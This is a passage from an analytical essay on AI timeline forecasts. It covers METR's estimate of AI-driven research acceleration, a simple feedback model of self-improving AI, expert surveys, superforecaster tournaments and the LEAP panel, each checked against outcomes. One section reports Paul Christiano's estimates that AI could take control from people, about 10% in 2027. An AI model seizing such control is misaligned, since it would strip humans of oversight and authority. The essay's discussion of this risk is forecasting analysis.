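A third explanation is that the estimate of 1.7 is too high. Someone who trusted the August model would have given a 4% chance to a speed-up this large. For METR's findings to raise that to 50%, they would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it was not. The redacted evidence may be that strong, but the public evidence doesn't seem to be, since reasonable analyses of the same benchmark scores range from 1.1 to 2.9. It would have been reasonable to give the August model's 4% less weight, because earlier versions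 of the model had contained serious mistakes. Those mistakes are also a reason not to rely much on the filtered model's date.

The surprise depends heavily on which of METR's figures one uses. Applying the 80% share to the others gives:

| Overall acceleration | AI's contribution to the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 1.4× | 1.3× |
| 1.9× | 1.7× |
| 2.9× | 2.5× |

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The figure for all developers would be only slightly above that range, while the main estimate is far outside it.

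### Doubts about the acceleration

The evidence of a change covers only one year at one company. Slower rivals would not matter much, because an SAR needs to appear at only one company. The larger concern is that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR acknowledged. If its normal rate was 25% higher than the measured rate, the ratio of 1.9 falls to about 1.5.

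Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate. The newest internal scores make a lasting change more plausible, but they come from three models that the public has never used and that finished training between July and October, a short period from which to extrapolate another year.

AECI also has limits. It favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and some of its benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. Using it in the AI Futures Model also requires assuming that equal gains on the index reflect equal multiples of effective compute. METR also listed reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further recently, and gains on the index had sometimes understated gains in practical use. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since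 published how well its base models predict text over time and proposed this as another measure of progress.

Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew slowly, which points towards a slower pace. His figures cover a different company and use a stricter reliability standard, so they don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic. But they suggest that benchmark scores can improve quickly while dependable help with real research improves slowly.

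Even if AI has sped up research by 1.7 times, the pace may not keep rising. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper on whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain itself. A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose AI does all the research, the supply of computers is fixed, and the research AI does each month is proportional to how good its software is. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of all the research done so far. Each doubling of the software then takes

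2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last and progress slows down, even though AI does all the work.

A speed-up from 1 to 1.7 does not show whether r is high or low, because a better coding tool would raise the pace once in either case. METR saw no strong sign of diminishing returns, which is some evidence that r is high, but readers cannot inspect the most relevant data. The 2027 date for an SAR depends less on r than the forecasts for later milestones such as TED-AI do, because most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration.

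### Other forecasters' reactions

Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%. If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thought anyone who changed their forecast a lot because of METR's report had been ignoring what the companies were already disclosing. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

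Paul Christiano's view changed more. In 2022 he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises his new view as a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself.

He set out his reasons in three Hinton Lectures that month. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates its own research. His main analogy, from the second lecture, was with mathematics, as reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He argued that a surge of AI-driven results in mathematics in October had surpassed the previous decade's progress,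 and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power, but it also attracts far more investment. The analogy is strongest for research whose results a program can check quickly, and weaker for choosing which large experiments to run, where a mistake can use up weeks of computing.

Christiano also estimated the risk that AI would take control from people. In the second lecture he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a material risk within six to 18 months. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his 10% estimate, which is for 2027 alone. Christiano put the chance at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That estimate has no deadline and assumes no significant extra precautions,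 so it is compatible with 10% for a single year.

Ege Erdil remained more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge, since even a 20% chance would require a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, much earlier than the date he had given in 2023 for automating remote jobs, though the milestones differ. For 2027 he predicted AI that could beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that could fold laundry at roughly human speed. The games prediction resembles the test he had set in 2023 for moving towards Cotra's dates.

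## What surveyed AI researchers expected

Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation made him a sceptic among the people debating timelines in November 2026, but it was very early by the standards of published AI researchers. In the latest large survey of them, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098. Being able to do every task sounds almost the same, but the forecast gave a 50% chance of that by 2042.

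### The four surveys

Katja Grace has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, for which her team invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. By 2023 the team was inviting authors from six conferences and journals. For the 2024 survey it wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the team analysed 1,580 responses. It published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, about 21 months after collecting the answers.

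The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to assume that science continues without a major disruption. A separate question is when machines will be able to do every occupation, which the team calls full automation of labour.

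| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two HLMI dates for 2022 come from different write-ups of the same survey. Not all respondents answer every question, and 1,714 of them gave an HLMI forecast in 2023.

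Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for HLMI hardly moved, while the date for full automation moved almost 30 years later. In the fourteen months before October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the full automation date 48 years earlier. IFLScience quotes the team as saying that researchers also expected 21 of 32 narrower milestones sooner than before. The team had just started recruiting participants from six venues instead of two, which might explain part of the change, although it described the two groups of participants as similar.

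Small changes between surveys mean little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a separate survey from late 2019. Two of its authors had worked on Grace's first survey. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to Grace's results. When the team resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, that group's combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

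Researchers also took early arrival more seriously than the 50% dates suggest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast from 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. HLMI is at least as demanding as the milestones that the AI Futures Project forecasts, so by the average researcher's forecast, that project's dates were not absurd.

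### From answers to a curve

The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways AI Impacts asks about dates. Some respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others give the probability that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, which is a curve that starts at zero at the time of the survey and usually has a long tail of late dates.

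Suppose a researcher answers 10, 30 and 70 years. A gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of 18 years fits these answers closely:

probability of arrival within t years = 1 − e^(−t/18) × (1 + t/18)

The formula gives 11% for 10 years, 50% for 30 and 90% for 70.

The team then averages everyone's curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. If a third of the researchers thought HLMI had a 90% chance of arriving by 2042, a third 50% and a third 10%, the published date would be 2042, although two thirds of them would strongly disagree with it. AI Impacts says that individual researchers did disagree a lot.

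Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. The choice of curve matters most for late dates. Suppose a researcher gives probabilities of 5%, 11% and 20% for arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years. A gamma distribution with shape 1 fits well and reaches 50% after 124 years, although the researcher gave no probability for any date beyond 40 years. Forecasts of full automation in the 2100s probably depend partly on such extrapolation.

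### Tasks and occupations

The two ways of asking about dates should give the same result. If asked for probabilities instead, the researcher who answered 10, 30 and 70 years should give about 11%, 31% and 65% for 10, 20 and 40 years. But in 2016, respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI typically chose one 40 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

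Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a much bigger difference. In all four surveys, researchers expected full automation of occupations to become possible 56 to 104 years later than HLMI. Yet it should become possible no later than HLMI, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. It should perhaps come even earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any occupation.

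AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so the gap can't come from having asked more cautious people about occupations. The occupations question is about when machines could do every job, not when employers would use them, although Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment. Grace's team doesn't know why the gap is so large but, according to Portfolio, thinks the definitions and wording may contribute. Perhaps people imagine a very capable computer when they read "every task" but think of surgeons and plumbers when they read "every occupation."

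Researchers gave answers half a century apart to similar questions about when machines will surpass people, so many probably had no settled view and worked out a date as they filled in the form. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and in 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Headlines usually report the HLMI date. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), Grace said her headline figure "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation, which had been much later in 2016. A newspaper could report 2098 as the researchers' forecast as accurately as 2042.

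In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz also objects to the 10% chance respondents gave that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI. He argues that any machine able to beat people at everything, with a completely different architecture, would already be far ahead of them at most things. His argument is reasonable, but the respondents' answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could do the last few tasks only slightly better than people.

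### Who replied

About 15% of the people Grace's team contacted took the 2023 survey, and 10% replied to the next one. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that these rates are normal. A 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. Her team pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress", so people who worried about extinction had no obvious extra reason to take part.

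A sample can be biased even when the response rate is normal. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, whose members know about the survey and are often enthusiastic about it. A few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. Grace thinks members of this community are probably more likely to take part, but too few to affect the results much.

A rough calculation supports her. Suppose the 10.3% of respondents who had thought a great deal about the subject all belonged to the community and were three times as likely to reply as anyone else. They would make up only about 3.7% of the people contacted. If they gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 and everyone else gave it about 47%, the combined figure would be 50%. Correcting for the difference in response rates would lower it to 48% and delay the 50% date by roughly a year.

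Most of Grace's own checks concern the survey's figures on extinction, which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had criticized, rather than its dates. Her main reply is that people who had thought little about the subject also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, but that doesn't show that they gave the same dates. Her one relevant comparison suggests that a more representative sample would have given earlier dates, because researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond and expected HLMI sooner than others did.

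Grace also argues that her team has little incentive to please its funders, because money for this kind of work is easy to find. That isn't entirely reassuring, since the money could be easy to find because funders share the team's concerns. But the team has kept almost all the questions the same since 2016, so its affiliations are a poor explanation for the change in answers.

The survey may also have missed many of the people who know the newest systems best. Grace's team thinks it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it samples. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Surveying more company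 researchers would therefore probably have produced earlier dates, though not necessarily more accurate ones, since people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies.

### Forecasts that can be checked

The surveys also cover narrower milestones, some of which AI has reached. In 2016, researchers expected 20 of the 32 milestones listed to become feasible within ten years.

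| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | about 2022 | Apparently late; Erdil predicts roughly human speed in 2027 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2016 | 2026 | Early, by about 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Date still ahead |
| Write a bestselling book | 2016 | 2049 | Date still ahead |
| Write simple Python programs | 2022 | about 2027 | Early, by 2023 or 2024 |
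| Solve a major open problem in mathematics | December 2024 | about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026, not formally validated |

If the researchers' probabilities were accurate, about half of the milestones would arrive before their 50% dates, so an early arrival doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. These six milestones are only a selection, so they aren't enough to judge how accurate the surveys were overall. They do suggest that researchers underestimated progress with language and code more than with robots.

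The Python forecast is the hardest to excuse, because researchers made it in 2022, when programmers were already using GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that writes code. A year later, when AI could perhaps already do the task according to 80,000 Hours, they moved the date to 2025. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to be able to write a bestseller before 2030, about two decades earlier than the 2016 respondents had, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

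The mathematics forecast may turn out to be the furthest off. Todd reports a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. As of late October nobody had formally validated the result, and Todd wrote that validation could take several years.

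OpenAI followed it on 6 October with 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. People still have to confirm that the computer checked the problem mathematicians meant. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

If the Navier–Stokes solution is correct, the surveyed researchers expected a 30-year wait and were wrong by about 28 years. If it isn't, the milestone has not been reached, but several hundred lesser results would still make 2054 look much too late, even if some contain mistakes. Few other people foresaw this. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

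The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own date for HLMI. Together, the dates imply that machines would be better than people at every task in 2042 but would need another twelve years to solve a major mathematical problem, even though HLMI would be cheap and thousands of copies could work on the problem at once. The gap is still possible, because human mathematicians have solved only one of the seven Millennium problems, and a machine could be better than all of them and still fail to solve another.

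### Knowing the technology and dating it

AI researchers know what current methods can't do and which obstacles outsiders tend to miss, so they are the natural people to ask. But predicting when a whole field will reach a distant goal is a different task from making a system work, and researchers face the same lack of feedback on such predictions as the forecasters in the 2012 audit.

The change in 2023 is a reason to doubt that the researchers' technical knowledge made their dates reliable. ChatGPT surprised the public, but GPT-3 had been available since 2020, and OpenAI had built both with methods that the field already knew. Researchers who had followed that work should have had less reason than the public to move a date by 13 years, let alone 48. GPT-4 was better evidence of rapid progress, so some revision was reasonable. Most respondents also specialise in one part of machine learning,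 and an expert in medical imaging, for example, may know little more than an informed outsider about how quickly language models are improving.

Gizmodo quotes a warning from Grace's team that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". Grace argues that governments have to guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to run the surveys, but not to prefer 2042 to 2098. The answers are stronger evidence that researchers are deeply uncertain and, as a group, don't rule out an early date.

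Researchers' opinions have probably changed since December 2024, but no survey of similar quality shows by how much. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is very small, and the poll's definition of AGI, matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, is a much lower standard than HLMI.

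## What superforecasters expected

The name "superforecaster" first meant the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The company Good Judgment Inc. has since certified a few more. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions, which resolved soon enough for them to learn from their mistakes. AI researchers know the technology better but rarely find out whether their predicted dates were right. In 2022 the institute, which studies forecasting, asked a group of superforecasters about AGI.

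### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts on threats to humanity, and only a minority of them specialised in AI. Everyone made individual forecasts and then revised them in teams over four stages. Each team also wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments.

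The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and for rationales that improved other people's forecasts. Waiting until 2100 to pay for accuracy on the longest-range questions was impractical, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it does not reward someone for holding an unusual view that later proves correct.

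One question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. Another asked for the date of "advanced AI", the four-part standard that includes a two-hour Turing test. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
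| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine gave a date, so the last column is weak evidence about AI experts in general. The superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views on long-run threats. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, though they moved little towards the experts' estimates. The AI experts' spread grew by 35%, but with only nine experts, one or two changes of mind could account for the increase.

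Some of the answers were also inconsistent. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability for a year of more than 15% economic growth was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second figure can't be lower if everyone answers consistently. Some respondents probably just meant "very unlikely" both times, so the exact figures aren't very meaningful.

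### Present costs and a modest multiplier

Several tournament questions matched inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, which makes it possible to see where the superforecasters disagreed with her. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares them:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 |
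| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2 years until 2040, then longer | 8.4 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The comparison is inexact because Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get on chips, while the tournament asked about retail prices. The tournament's question about algorithms also covered only image recognition.

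Spending made the largest difference to the result. At the superforecasters' rate, the largest training run would cost:

$35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $300 million in 2050

The superforecasters' estimate was less than a third of what Cotra expected for 2025. Many of them had multiplied the cost of recent projects by a modest factor. Their teams argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running out of text to train on. One team wondered whether researchers had been training expensive models to show off, and whether companies would soon stop paying for them.

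Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 had cost about $60 million, already well above the median forecast for the end of 2024. Some forecasters had also used old data on the price of computing without realising it, and predicted future prices higher than current ones. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* leaned towards ignoring the tournament's spending forecasts altogether.

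With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 20% chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% with her own inputs. The median year with the superforecasters' inputs is 2080 in one of Hadshar's write-ups and 2090 in another.

But slower inputs explain only part of the disagreement. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, repeated the exercise with a model from Epoch AI that estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of from the brain. These are the chances of transformative AI by 2070:

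| Source | Probability |
|---|---|
| Epoch's model with its default inputs | 76% |
| The same model with superforecasters' inputs | 53% |
| Superforecasters asked directly | 3.8% |

Replacing the inputs lowers the probability by 23 percentage points, and the superforecasters' direct forecast is another 49 points lower. Some of the second gap comes from definitions, since the direct question required 15% economic growth in a year. Even so, most superforecasters evidently did not believe that enough computation would produce transformative AI on a schedule close to the one in these models.

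### The long view

In its rationale, one team attributed most of its internal disagreement to how far back its members looked. Those who expected AI within a decade were extrapolating from the progress of the past year or two. The others remembered that people had been working on AI for about 75 years and that many optimistic predictions, including Kurzweil's, had failed in that time.

Many forecasters also thought that larger models would not be enough and that AGI needed at least one new breakthrough, which nobody can schedule. Some expected most of the work to come in the final stretch, as it had with driverless cars. One team pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so a trend line can't show where growth will slow down. The definition of advanced AI also pushed forecasts later, because a single system had to meet all four criteria and forecasters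 doubted that a developer with a powerful new model would bother to test it on a 1984 Atari game.

These are sensible reasons for a wide distribution, and the hardware-based dates that passed without AGI are a reason to doubt confident forecasts of its early arrival. They are weaker reasons for assigning only a 1% probability to 2030. A breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict could also come soon, and an S-shaped curve might flatten next year or after another thousandfold increase in computing. One team acknowledged that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

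### The questions that have resolved

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four concerned AI benchmarks or contests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
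| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the olympiad, the Brier scores are:

superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible. The experts' figure is almost the same as Paul Christiano's 8%, and Yudkowsky's 16% was more accurate than any of them.

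One result like this can't show that a forecaster is bad. Someone whose probabilities are perfectly accurate will still see about one in 43 of their 2.3% events happen. It does provide some evidence about which group to trust, because the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Suppose a reader began by thinking it three times as likely that the superforecasters were the better guide to AI. After the gold medal, the odds would be:

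3 × (2.3 ÷ 8.6) ≈ 0.8 to 1

The reader would now lean very slightly towards the experts. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, which would be decisive if the questions were independent. But rapid progress in language models affected all four, so a forecaster who didn't expect it would do badly on every one. The four results together therefore count for somewhere between one and four independent surprises.

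Across all 38 questions combined, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of many participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts on the climate questions as well as on AI, and although this made them less accurate about AI, it made them more accurate about climate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, compared with the experts' $3.50 and an actual price of $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon capture, the experts by more.

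### The LEAP panel

In the summer of 2025 the institute began a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A median from the panel therefore doesn't show how widely the experts disagree.

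The panel's definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The forecast is for the date when most panellists will agree that such a system exists, so any delay in persuading them makes that date later.

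In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When asked to assume that it would, the median expert gave 2050 as the year of arrival and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

These are conditional medians, which leave out every future in which AGI arrives later or never. To put those futures back, multiply by the chance of arrival before 2100:

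chance of AGI by a given year = 0.8 × chance by that year if it arrives before 2100

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability passes 50% when the middle column reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from two separate answers, but it puts the experts' ordinary median about seven years after 2050, the year that would appear in a headline.

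The effect grows as the chance of arrival falls. Someone who gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving this century, and so thought it probably would not, could still give a conditional median of 2035.

The superforecasters are no longer clearly more cautious than the experts. In 2022 their date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but by 2026 their date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. This comparison is rough because the definitions and the experts had both changed. The panel's repeated question about AI's impact in 2040 allows a better one. It uses a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap.

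The spring forecasts came half a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The institute's next two waves covered catastrophes, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and gains in health and wealth, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

### LEAP forecasts against events

Some of the panel's short-range forecasts can already be checked. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, published a comparison in October 2026.

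| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most panellists lower | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Panel median 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
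| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The panel's median forecast for 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro was 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored higher when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* came out. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while experts did somewhat better.

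Todd's account of his own errors probably applies to other panellists. He was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score has gone from 2% to 4%, a comparable gain from 10% would take it to 20%, but he expected something closer to 12%.

The time-horizon forecasts look better in the table than they really were. All three groups expected about a doubling from the 1.5 hours on record in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview supplied it within three weeks. The panel also estimated when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. From 1.5 hours that takes:

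log₂(8 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.4 doublings

Even at METR's slow long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, this extrapolation gives August 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2037. The experts therefore expected progress to slow markedly, and the public expected it to nearly stop.

Not every group of forecasters has underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents to another survey expected the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 to be 40%, and it was 40.7%. They were also close on several other benchmarks, though their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

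The cautious forecasts about the wider economy held. Most of the panel expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd, who had agreed with them, found none. AI assisted 5.7% of working hours, which was more than the experts expected but still a small share. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* gives their next forecasts as 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030.

### Does the skill transfer?

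The case for trusting superforecasters on AGI is that forecasting is partly a general skill. They start from base rates, change their minds in small steps, and have less to gain than AI specialists from believing that AI will soon transform everything. They also raised their estimates of AI's impact between 2025 and 2026, as one would hope of people who respond to evidence.

Most governments survive the year and most feared wars don't start, so a forecaster who leans towards no change will usually do well on short geopolitical questions. That habit may fail in AI forecasts, because on a steep exponential it leads to large errors that grow with the length of the forecast. Suppose some quantity grows tenfold a year, and a cautious forecaster expects growth of only √10, or about 3.2-fold. The forecast will be too low by a factor of about 3.2 after one year and 10,000 after eight.

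Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to long-run questions, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The tournament's results so far support that warning. Participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not hold noticeably different views about long-run risks, so their scores don't show which side to believe.

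This also counts against the AI safety community. Karger and Rosenberg's team found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The team suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed. Superforecasters can do the same when a question will be resolved too late to affect their record.

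Forecasters with strong records don't always give late dates. Less than three months after the XPT closed, Samotsvety, whose members include several superforecasters, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. It used a different definition of AGI from the XPT's, and ChatGPT had come out in between, but its members had also spent much more time on AI than most tournament participants. Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered at least as much as general forecasting skill.

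The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress count more against some of their forecasts than others. Their 2060 date for advanced AI rested on tests of language, programming and general knowledge, the same kinds of ability they had just underestimated, so it deserves little weight now. They also gave a 3.8% chance of explosive economic growth by 2070, which depends on factories, regulation and investment as well as software. Chatbots' exam results are much weaker evidence about growth, and the economy has so far behaved roughly as the superforecasters expected.

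## Why the community's dates came earlier than outside experts' dates

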